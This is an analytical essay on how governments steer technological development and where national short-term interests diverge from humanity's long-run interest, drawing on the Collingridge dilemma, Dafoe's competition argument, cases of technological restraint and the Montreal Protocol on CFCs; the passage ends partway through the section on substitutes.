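# Steering technological progress: short-term state priorities and the long-run interests of humanity

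## What it means to steer technology, and where the interests of states and humanity part

Steering technology means deliberately changing which technologies people develop, or when those technologies arrive, through money, rules, agreements or restraint. National governments do most of the steering because they have the budgets and make the laws. Their short-term priorities are usually benefits to their own country within a few years, such as security, growth, jobs or a lead over a rival. These priorities can conflict with the long-run global interest, which is what benefits people in all countries taken together, including people not yet born.

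### Rate and direction

Technological progress has both a rate, which is how fast technology advances overall, and a direction, which is the choice of technologies that people develop and improve. Political debate tends to treat technology as a single quantity and consider only the rate. If a carmaker moves half its engineers from petrol engines to batteries, the direction changes but the amount of research stays the same. Stirling, a science policy researcher, has asked how societies might give the direction of research as much care as its pace. "Just doing more R&D" (research and development) will not achieve the United Nations' development goals, the economist Tommaso Ciarli (2024) wrote in *Changing Directions*, a talk summarising a larger report of the same name.

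Governments can steer technology by paying for research, buying early versions of a product, subsidising its makers or users, taxing its competitors, banning a product, setting technical standards, or signing treaties with other governments. Researchers can also hold back voluntarily, as molecular biologists did in 1974 when they paused certain gene-splicing experiments.

Some of these means target a technology much more precisely than others. A ban or a purchase order specifies the technology, while a tax on pollution specifies only the harm and leaves firms to find the remedy. Tax relief for business research gives very little direction, because the firm usually picks the project, yet this is the kind of support that has grown. Between 2004 and 2024 its cost rose from 0.05% to 0.16% of GDP, according to the OECD's *Government support for business R&D approaches record highs* (2026), which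 puts direct grants and purchases at only 0.10%. Businesses account for 73% of all research spending in the OECD's member countries, which are mostly rich democracies (OECD, 2026), so firms already make many of the decisions about direction.

### Why early choices last

In the early 1950s the US Navy adopted reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, partly because they are compact. When the US government then wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly, its engineers knew this design best. American firms sold it abroad, operators learned to run it, and rival designs cooled by gas or heavy water fell behind in most countries. Economists call this path dependence, where an early lead makes a technology cheaper or more useful, and so harder to displace. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that one of the rivals might well have been better with the same investment.

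Research can also settle into a path this way. In an interview with UNU-MERIT, a United Nations University institute in Maastricht, Ciarli said that organisations with a stake in one line of research make it very hard to change course.

Path dependence would matter less if people could judge a technology well at the start, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they usually cannot. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Part of the later difficulty is technical, but much of it is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that people and institutions arrange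 their lives around a technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

The essay *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that the dilemma is real but tries to account for both halves of the problem. Both halves are matters of degree, since people foresee some harms early and societies replace some entrenched technologies at a bearable cost. Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies that stay easy to correct rather than hoping for better forecasts. But even a government with perfect foresight could choose badly for the world if most of the harm it foresaw would fall on other countries.

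### Ten states

In a hypothetical world of ten equal states, a new technology brings the state that develops it a benefit of 5 now and later does 1 unit of harm to every state, including the developer. If one state alone develops it, that state gains 5 − 1 = 4. The other nine lose 1 each, and the world as a whole loses 5, since the total harm is 10 and the benefit is only 5.

The other nine states face the same choice. Whatever the others do, a state that develops the technology gains 5 and loses 1 as a result, so it is 4 better off than if it had held back. If all ten develop it, each gains 5 but loses 10, leaving every state 5 worse off than if none had.

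Economists call a cost or benefit an external effect when it falls on others and so does not enter the decision of whoever causes it. Here the external effect is the cost of 9 that a developer imposes on its neighbours. A state gains from the technology if the benefit exceeds 1, but the world gains only if it exceeds 10, so with any benefit between 1 and 10 a state would gain from a technology that leaves the world poorer. A very large state that bore 6 of the total cost of 10 would leave the technology alone out of self-interest, which is one reason to expect more restraint from big countries than from small ones, other things being equal.

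States also neglect useful work for the same reason. Suppose a project costs one state 3 and brings each of the ten states 1. The world gains 7, but the state that pays loses 2, so no state starts it alone. If every state paid for one such project, each would spend 3 and receive 10. But states would have to agree to do this, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

Real cases are more complicated because benefits and harms are uncertain, states are unequal, and a technology may give its developer an advantage over rivals in addition to any direct benefit.

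### Why the future counts for little

In the example the harm comes later, and governments have several reasons to give later harms little weight. Elected governments face voters every four or five years, and research programmes often take longer than that to produce results. Tight budgets make this worse, according to *R&D investment slowing in OECD countries* (2025), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. It attributes the fall in research spending growth, from 3.6% to 2.4% in 2023, to debt and inflation, which pushed policymakers towards quick gains. The evidence is thin, since many things slow research spending, and the OECD now puts growth at 2.6% in both 2023 and 2024. Rivalry also shortens governments' horizons, because a government that expects to lose a war or a market next year has little attention left for the distant future.

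Discounting is the standard method economists use to compare amounts at different dates. They divide a future amount by 1 plus the discount rate, once for every year of waiting. At a rate of 1%, damage of 100 a century from now counts as about 37 today. At 5%, it counts as about 0.8, so it is almost ignored.

Some discounting is defensible. Later generations will probably be richer, so a given loss may hurt them less, and money invested now can grow to compensate them. Impatience alone is harder to defend as a reason when the person who waits for the benefit and the person who suffers the damage live a hundred years apart.

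Discounting would cause trouble even without rivalry between states. If the damage in the ten-state example comes a century from now and is discounted at 1% a year, the world's total loss of 10 counts as 3.7, which is less than the benefit of 5. A single world government using that rate would also develop the technology, and would refrain only if the rate were below about 0.7%. The conflict between countries and the conflict between generations are therefore separate problems, and a treaty between governments that all discount heavily might correct only the first.

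States have some legitimate reasons to prioritise the near term. Governments answer to living citizens, who can remove them, and nobody has a mandate from future generations or a reliable way of learning what they will want. Some near-term threats are also real. European Defence Agency figures show that spending on defence research in the European Union rose from €9 billion in 2020 to an expected €17 billion in 2025. A Swedish defence researcher quoted in *Europe's R&D defence spending surges amid Ukraine war* (Yanatma, 2025) names Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as the main cause. Poor countries also have good reason to seek growth in the next ten years where families lack electricity or clean water.

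The best-known attempt to respect the claims of both present and future people is *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a UN commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland, then prime minister of Norway. It defines sustainable development as development that meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. The definition also gives overriding priority to the essential needs of the world's poor, which readers often forget. The report treats the limits to development as partly technological, and therefore as something people can change.

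### How much research serves global goals

In 2015 the UN General Assembly turned this idea into 17 Sustainable Development Goals, with 169 targets for 2030, covering areas such as hunger, health, clean energy and climate. The goals are a rough measure of the long-run global interest and extend only to 2030, but they can be used for quantitative analysis. Ciarli, Aldoh and colleagues used them this way in *Changing Directions* (2022), the report of the STRINGS project, which involved seven universities and the UN Development Programme (UNDP).

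The UNDP's *Science, technology and innovation is not addressing world's most urgent problems* summarises their finding that 60% to 80% of published research and 95% to 98% of innovation activity have no relation to the goals. These figures mainly describe richer countries. In low-income countries, 60% to 80% of research does relate to the goals, Ciarli told UNU-MERIT, but those countries produce only 0.2% of the world's published research. About 60% of the goal-related research concerns health, mostly the diseases of rich countries.

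Confraria, Ciarli and Noyons (2022), in *Countries' research priorities in relation to the Sustainable Development Goals*, used keywords and citations to decide which papers "relate" to a goal. They gathered keywords for 16 of the goals from UN documents, policy reports, scientific papers and web forums. They then searched the Web of Science, a large database of publications, using a map that divides it into 4,013 clusters of papers that cite one another. If a large enough share of the papers in a cluster contained the keywords for a goal, they counted every paper in the cluster, and otherwise they counted none. The sensible aim was to include relevant papers that a keyword search alone would miss, such as one on a tropical disease that policy documents don't mention.

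The share of research that relates to the goals depends heavily on what counts as "large enough". Under the looser of two thresholds, about half of all research from 2015 to 2019 relates to at least one goal, well above the 20% to 40% the headline implies. For the goal of ending poverty, the looser threshold counts more than 15 times as much research as the strict one.

Purnell (2022), in *A comparison of different methods of identifying publications*, rebuilt the method for the climate goal with a threshold of 15%, so up to 85% of the papers in an accepted cluster might contain none of the keywords. The method also rejected a paper with "climate change" in its abstract, apparently because the rest of its cluster was about other things. Three other methods produced lists of similar length, but any two of the four lists shared only 13% to 29% of their combined papers.

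The method may also miss research that turns out to serve the goals in ways that keywords don't reveal. This may include some work in mathematics, astronomy and nuclear physics, where Confraria and colleagues found especially little goal-related research. And research can be related to a goal without helping anyone reach it.

Estimates for patents differ even more. *A global map of technological inventions* (2022), a chapter of the STRINGS report, finds that 1.9% of inventions patented from 2001 to 2017 relate to the Sustainable Development Goals. *Patent Data Show One-Third of Inventions Relate to the SDGs* (Harrison, 2024), from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents, reports 31.4% of patents now in force, counting all patents on the same invention as one. Most of that figure comes from goal 9, on industry, innovation and infrastructure, under which the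 agency counts much of electronics and manufacturing. Excluding every invention linked to goal 9 would leave about 12%, which is still six times the STRINGS share. The agency also classifies inventions generously under other goals. For example, blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, accounts for most of the innovation it counts toward reducing poverty.

Rafols, Noyons and colleagues, who include members of the STRINGS team, argue in *Visualising plural mappings of science for Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)* that gaps like these come more from different readings of the goals than from technical errors. The headline percentages are therefore weak evidence about how much research serves humanity. Comparisons between countries look more reliable, because Confraria and colleagues got very similar results from both thresholds. They found that countries that do badly on a goal do relatively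 more research on it when the goal concerns poverty, hunger, clean water or industry, but clearly not when it concerns responsible consumption. The rich countries with the most wasteful habits do not specialise in that subject. Germany does comparatively badly on consumption and climate, but devotes no more than the average share of its research to either.

This is roughly what the ten-state example would predict, since hunger and dirty water hurt the country that has them, whereas much of the damage from consumption and emissions falls on other countries. The fit is loose, though. Ciarli's team found no such match for education, even though bad schools also hurt the country that has them. Some problems may attract little research because they are hard to research. Ciarli cites the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not solve the problems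 of its ghettos. Ciarli thinks part of the answer is that the mathematics of a moon landing is easier than the politics of fixing a ghetto.

### The share that goes to defence

Budgets show more directly what governments want. In fiscal year 2024, the US federal government gave defence $105.7 billion, or 53%, of its $199.3 billion for research and research facilities, according to *Federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant*, a table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Defence's preliminary share for 2025 is 51.3%, and the White House requested 60.8% for 2026, according to NCSES's *Distribution of federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant*. The share would have risen because the request cut defence research by only 3%, compared with 36% for health research and 67% for energy research.

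European governments divide their research money very differently. Defence received 5.8% of public research budgets in the European Union in 2025, slightly less than health at 6.7%, according to Fabbri's *Research and development* (2026). Sweden's share was 4% in 2024 and, provisionally, 5% in 2026, according to Statistics Sweden's *Share of GBARD allocated to defence and total civil socioeconomic objectives* (2026). The European figures may be too low. For 2023, the EU's statistical office counted €4.07 billion of defence research, while the European Defence Agency counted €11 billion. Yanatma attributes the gap to different methods. Even by the agency's count, defence would receive only about a tenth of the total.

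These shares are not directly comparable with the STRINGS percentages, because they measure money while STRINGS counts papers, and secret military research never reaches the Web of Science. Public budgets also fund the smaller part of research. Total American research spending reached about $1 trillion in 2024, and federal defence money made up roughly a tenth of it. Some military research also has civilian uses.

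Public research budgets across OECD countries fell by 4.1% after inflation in 2024, the OECD reports. Defence research budgets still grew by 1.2% overall, and by 11.5% in the European Union and 17.9% in Japan. Budgets for energy and environment research, which had grown strongly in previous years, fell by 8.0%.

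## The argument that competition between states makes steering impossible

All ten states in the earlier example would have been better off if none had developed the technology, and a few might have refused it on principle. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that competition eliminates states that refuse or pushes them to adopt the technology. He called this argument "military-economic adaptationism" in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). If he is right, people's wishes have little effect on which technologies spread in the long run.

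### Dafoe's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Some technologies add to a state's military power or wealth.
2. A state that declines such a technology loses ground to states that adopt it.
3. A state that loses enough ground suffers defeat, gives in to threats, or saves itself by imitating its rivals.
4. Over long periods, therefore, technology follows competitive advantage, whatever people would have preferred.

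Japan went through this process in the 19th century. For more than two centuries its rulers had kept foreign trade and firearms under tight control. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed American steam warships into what is now Tokyo Bay, and Japan soon opened its ports under threat of force. Within 15 years a new government had taken power, and it began importing the railways, factories and weapons of the countries it feared.

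The argument does not require anyone to want the technology for its own sake. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe recalled a well-known saying that technology merely opens a door, and replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

The argument describes a process that, like natural selection, needs no foresight. It also requires that at least one capable state be willing to adopt the technology and that no higher authority be able to stop it. Dafoe later extended the idea to how states organise themselves internally in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), written with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel.

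### Determinism, social choice and scale

Strong technological determinism is the view that technology advances by a logic of its own and society has to adapt. Many historians and sociologists reject it, arguing that people choose between designs, fund some and outlaw others, so society shapes technology at least as much as the reverse. Dafoe observes that scholars mostly use "determinism" to criticize other people's work, and he tries to defend the part he thinks is true. In his version the pressure comes from other states, so the argument doesn't depend on technology having a logic of its own.

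The historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position, which he called technological momentum. Like Collingridge, he thought people lose control of a technology as it matures, and he attributed this to the factories, trained staff and customers that build up around it. In a 1969 study, Hughes followed German chemists who had learned to combine hydrogen with other substances at high pressure. Their company used the method to make ammonia, then methanol, then petrol from coal, partly because it already had the engineers and the plant. The petrol cost too much to sell without state support, and in 1933 the company made a deal with Hitler's government.

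The technological momentum Hughes describes comes from inside a country, so a determined government could overcome it, for instance by compensating the people who depend on the old technology. A government cannot so easily use payments to end competition from abroad.

Dafoe thinks social choice and determinism can both be true, at different scales of analysis. The Swedish parliament debated and rejected state money for railways for more than 25 years, and one objection was that trains might spread cholera. Someone who studies those debates will see a political choice that could have gone either way, but across Europe as a whole, nearly every country built railways between 1830 and 1900. Dafoe's view seems right, but it limits how much a government can learn from the argument, because governments make their decisions at the smaller scale.

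### Two centuries of technology adoption

The broadest test of a similar idea comes from Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at *The Economist*. They observe that new technologies hurt established interests, which lobby governments to block them, and that governments often give in. They expect governments to resist this lobbying more when foreign threats make it dangerous to fall behind.

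*Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) tracks 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. It measures how fast the amount of each technology in use per person grew each year, and leaves out the years after a technology became outdated.

Milner and Solstad measured competition with an index of how concentrated power is among states. They calculated each state's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. They added up the squares of these shares, subtracted 1/n (where n is the number of states), divided the result by 1 − 1/n, and took the square root. The index is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. If two states out of ten held half each, it would be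 0.67. A low value means power is widely spread, which they take to mean stronger competition. Wars and military disputes were indeed more common when the index was low.

When the index falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the model predicts that adoption speeds up from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Over 20 years, the use of a technology per person would grow about threefold instead of 2.3-fold. The effect is about a fifth larger when televisions and cash machines are excluded, which fits the theory well because they do little for a country's defence.

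The evidence that competition causes the faster adoption is weaker. Changes in concentration help predict later changes in adoption, and not the reverse, but Milner and Solstad say this kind of test cannot establish cause and effect. The index has the same value for every country in a given year, so their roughly 80,000 observations contain only 188 yearly values of it. Much else changed over those two centuries, and when they allow for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect on the worldwide pace of adoption shrinks by about a third. Steel and energy use are also partly results of technology, although the finding holds without them.

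The study illustrates the mechanism with Sweden. Private attempts to build railways failed there in the 1840s. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments, with one future finance minister comparing railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building them. The case is good evidence that a war among the great powers changed Swedish minds, but it is weaker evidence about the index, because concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. By the study's estimate, a fall of that size would add less than half a percentage point to the yearly growth in adoption.

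The study also measures adoption rather than invention. For these 20 technologies, Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention. They chose technologies that many countries had adopted, so the sample could not include one that most countries had refused. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether governments could have steered research towards something else. If adoption slows when competition is weak, governments also have some freedom to refuse a technology at those times.

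### A conjecture about the very long run

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture also covers invention. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. That exception would cover human extinction and, presumably, a permanent worldwide halt to research.

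The conjecture does not depend on rivalry, since curiosity and commerce might be enough to drive development. It is very hard to refute, because any capability that people still lack may come later. But it does not specify when or in what order capabilities will arrive, and different technologies can often provide the same capability. A society that wants cheap electricity without carbon emissions could get it from nuclear reactors or solar panels. Bostrom himself has long argued for influencing the order so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones.

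In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the parts of technology are so intertwined that stopping a dangerous one would require ending all progress (quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). His evidence was the attempt to keep military science separate from open science, which he thought had worked for "perhaps half a decade". But secrecy is a hard test of selective control because rivals still want what is hidden, whereas a country that has decided a technology is useless or repugnant won't seek it.

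### Technologies that people left alone

Some researchers think this argument exaggerates the competitive pressure. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and lists valuable ones that people have slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Without any formal agreement, countries with quite different cultures have also held back from genetically modifying humans.

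Grace adds that progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. This example is less convincing than it looks, because chemists tried to purify penicillin in the early 1930s and found it too unstable. Mass production came during the Second World War, when governments had a military reason to pay for it.

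Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has catalogued such cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Its researchers have investigated three of them: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. The catalogue also has a longer list of plausible cases that they have not investigated, from airships to the use of nuclear explosions in construction. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas described dozens more in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, and has put his full list at about 160 candidates, many of which need further study.

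These lists count against Dafoe only if someone had a real incentive to go ahead. Challenge trials are a good test case. In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, they vaccinate a small group of volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which can give an answer in two months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered through one campaign group. Researchers ran a COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

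AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have shortened COVID-19 vaccine development by two months, based on the roughly four months that Pfizer's final trial took from July 2020. At the pandemic's average monthly rate of losses, those two months would have saved the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccines became available, estimates that only 20,000 lives would have been saved.

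Even the two months are doubtful, because the estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. They would have had to produce the virus to medical standards and find a dose that causes only mild illness, and AI Impacts itself puts the minimum time for all the preparations at eight months. Nobody had identified the virus eight months before July 2020. Researchers who started in January would have been ready in September and had results in November, when Pfizer published its own. A much riskier plan, in which volunteers met infected patients directly from March, might have saved six months, but AI Impacts calls that figure very speculative. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study with a range of one to eight months.

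It is also unclear who was tempted to run challenge trials. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned billions of dollars more from an earlier launch, but the ethics committees that review such trials had no share in those profits and would have taken the blame if a volunteer had died. Governments had much more at stake, and British and American officials took the idea seriously in 2020. But no rival ran challenge trials either, so no government was losing ground to one that did. The case suggests that a widely shared ethical rule can outweigh a large public benefit, but it doesn't show that such a rule can withstand pressure from a competitor.

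Nuclear power is a better test, because some countries gave it up while their neighbours kept it. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, whereas France gets most of its electricity from reactors. AI Impacts estimates that countries lose $1 billion to $10 billion a year, plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives, through such decisions. Even the higher sum would be less than 0.5% of Italy's national income, and Italy can import French electricity. Most of the health benefit of nuclear power would be cleaner air for everybody, which earns no company a profit.

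Restraint can also reduce the incentive to develop a technology over time. According to Rick Korzekwa's review for AI Impacts, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), the cost of nuclear reactors fell until about 1970 as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry in the 1970s, so regulation was probably only partly responsible. Korzekwa concedes that uncertainty about who could have captured the benefits is the best reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

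Similar doubts apply to Maas's list. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. Maas replies more generally that unbuilt technologies leave few records, so historians probably underestimate how often people held back from developing them. This may be true, but the surviving records often come from a project's promoters, who had reason to exaggerate its promise.

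### How tightly competition binds

The catalogue does not refute Dafoe, then, but each step of his argument leaves more room than the conclusion suggests.

Some technologies clearly add to a state's power or wealth, but governments often cannot tell in advance which ones will. The argument also doesn't apply to choices between technologies that offer similar advantages, because a government could pick the least harmful of them without losing anything to its rivals.

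The claim that a state loses ground by declining a technology is true only if other things are equal, and they rarely are. Suppose two equal economies both grow at 2% a year, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 2.1%. After 50 years the other economy is about 5% smaller, but good schools or a well-run tax system could easily make up that difference. If the technology raises growth to 3%, the gap is 39%, which is much harder to ignore. States compete with their total strength, and most technologies are a small part of that. According to Maas, the English went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. England still became a stronger naval power than the Dutch, who had sawn ships' timber with windmills since the 1590s.

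A state that falls behind its rivals is also not always defeated or forced to imitate them. It can rely on allies or buy what it doesn't make, and conquest has become rarer since 1945. Japan's rulers kept to their chosen policy for more than 200 years before Perry arrived, partly because no rival strong enough to challenge them had tried.

Those two centuries also matter for the final step. It may be possible to delay even an inevitable technology, and a delay can be very valuable if people use the time to learn. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing a country a benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of doing it a harm of 50. Building it immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average. If ten years of research would reveal which outcome to expect, the country could wait and build only in the good case. Waiting would then be worth 8 on average, or about 6 after discounting at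 3% a year.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formally models this trade-off. People in the model learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Use is risky because they can't reverse it, but they are impatient and would rather not wait. Holding back today preserves the option of stopping for good if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Competition can remove that option, since a rival that builds the technology in the meantime may impose the harm on everyone.

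Whether the rival would want to build depends on whom the technology would harm. Grace compares three simple games. In an ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 unit by building weapons and the better-armed side takes 10 from the other, so each side does best to build regardless of what the other does. If building by either side destroys both, neither has any reason to build. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each side does best to copy the other, and mutual restraint becomes stable if each can trust the other not to build. Many dangerous technologies may be closer to this third game than to an arms race, although governments can disagree widely about the odds of destruction, and the more optimistic one may build anyway.

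### Where the argument is strongest and weakest

Dafoe's argument is strongest when a technology gives one state a large and rapid advantage that others can neither buy nor offset, as steam warships did in 1853. It is also strong when most of the harm falls on other countries or later generations, and when states cannot check whether their rivals are holding back. An even spread of power makes restraint harder to maintain, because more states are then able to abandon it.

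The argument is much weaker when the technology offers only a small advantage, when its benefits go to the public at large, or when whoever builds it would share in the damage. Maas finds that states gave up technologies more readily when development was long and uncertain, with no profitable products along the way, and when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He thinks AI has few of these features. Korzekwa adds that scientists have the most influence early, before a large industry exists. Restraint is easier still when there is a good substitute, because a state that gives up the dangerous technology then loses very little to its rivals.

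## Ozone-depleting chemicals: replacing a technology by treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that American companies began selling as refrigerants around 1930. Unlike the gases they replaced, they don't burn and are hardly toxic. Manufacturers also used them in air conditioners, foam and, above all, spray cans. Governments have ended almost all of these uses under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty.

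CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. There, ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂), and then loses it when it meets a free oxygen atom. The chlorine can then react with more ozone, so a single atom destroys thousands of molecules. NOAA (2026), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, explains that the loss is especially severe over Antarctica because winds trap very cold air in which clouds form, and the cloud particles help the chlorine destroy ozone.

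### What governments and producers wanted

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Nobody had yet observed such damage, and an executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". American consumers took it seriously anyway and soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, at little cost because other propellants were available.

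European governments refused to follow. Their voters cared less about ozone, and industry warned that regulation would destroy tens of thousands of jobs. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. The European Community settled for voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFCs.

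American policy also wavered. In 1982, under President Reagan, US delegates to the international talks indicated that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. A year later the United States proposed that other countries copy its ban, which would have cost it almost nothing. The Europeans preferred a cap on production capacity, which they already met. It would have cost them little because their factories had capacity to spare.

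In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. The following year DuPont backed international limits on CFCs. Its motives remain unclear, but Sunstein thinks public relations mattered, since CFCs were not especially profitable. He also thinks American producers expected to do better than foreign rivals in a market for substitutes. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production would not move to those outside the agreement. European officials suspected that American firms had already developed the substitutes in secret.

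### What the United States expected to gain

In the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals and the budget office opposed them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the costs of the cuts. The EPA's own estimates, which Sunstein reproduces, also showed benefits exceeding costs.

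| Estimates for the United States | No controls | US acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |
| Benefit (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these figures, the United States would get back 65 times its costs even if no other country acted. Like the very large state in the ten-state example, it had enough at stake to act alone but still had good reason to want a treaty. Other countries' emissions were growing, and by 2100 they would have destroyed about half the ozone layer whatever Americans did, so acting alone would mostly have delayed the loss.

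The estimates are open to question. The EPA counted more than five million American skin cancer deaths up to 2165, used a low discount rate that gave distant deaths unusually high weight, and may have wanted the treaty to look good. A 1997 Canadian study of global effects up to 2060 gives a much lower ratio of benefits to costs, with benefits of about $1.1 trillion and costs of $235 billion. Still, unilateral action would have paid for itself even if the EPA had overstated the benefit sixtyfold.

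### The bargain

Delegates from more than 60 countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had asked for a 95% cut in CFCs. The European Community, led by France, Italy and Britain, wanted only a freeze while scientists learned more. They compromised on a 50% cut by 1998 and a freeze from 1992 on halons, related chemicals that contain bromine and are used in fire extinguishers.

India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of the world's CFCs. Both expected to need many more refrigerators, and India was planning to expand its CFC production, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. They also had less to gain, because the skin cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people. The delegates allowed poorer countries to increase their use up to a limit for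 ten years before making cuts. India and China still stayed out, and either could have undone much of the treaty's benefit by building its own CFC factories.

### Why joining became each state's best choice

No world government could compel India or China to join the treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that need no outside enforcer because joining and complying serve each party's own interest. He concluded that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

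In a simplified version of his reasoning, ten equal states use CFCs. Each state that phases them out bears a cost of 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If four states do it together, each gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. None of the four wants to leave, because the remaining three would then lose by continuing and would stop. A fifth state would gain 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining but 4 by staying out, so the treaty stops at four members. The world gains 26, compared with 65 if all ten took part.

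The negotiators changed these payoffs with trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The restrictions also covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose each of the ten states loses trade worth 1 with every state on the other side of the treaty. Once six states have joined, a seventh loses 6 by staying out. If it joins, it loses 3 in trade with the remaining outsiders and a net 2.5 on its own phase-out, or 5.5 in all. It therefore joins, and the eighth then has even more reason to join.

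With only five members the same sum favours staying out, by 5 to 6.5, so there is a tipping point. Barrett argued in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement* (2016) that states find it fairly easy to coordinate but struggle to enforce cooperation. The trade restrictions turned an enforcement problem into something closer to a coordination problem. Each state would now join if it expected enough others to do so, and when all ten are members nobody loses any trade. The treaty also took effect only after 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to sign did not risk bearing the cost alone.

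A threat to restrict trade works only if other countries believe it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The threat was believable for CFCs because producers in member countries were glad to see outside competitors shut out. But poor countries could fairly have called it coercion if rich countries had offered them nothing in return.

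In London in 1990, the members therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. In the ten-state example, any payment above 2.5 would persuade a state to phase out CFCs even without a trade threat. The members promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

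Regular reviews made it easier to tighten the limits. At least every four years, panels of scientists and engineers, with many of the engineers drawn from industry, report on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes work and what they cost. Members can use these findings to speed up the schedule for a chemical already in the treaty, and if they can't all agree, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone without a new round of ratification. Governments could therefore start with a cut they knew they could manage. By 1990 even ICI saw commercial opportunities in substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a firm timetable. In London, governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

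### Whether the substitutes or the treaty came first

Sceptics think the treaty did little more than formalise what states already wanted. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler pointed out in 1997 that many countries had cut their CFC emissions before the treaty required it, and by more than it required. If cheap substitutes were on the way, governments gave up very little by signing, and we can learn little from this case about harder ones.

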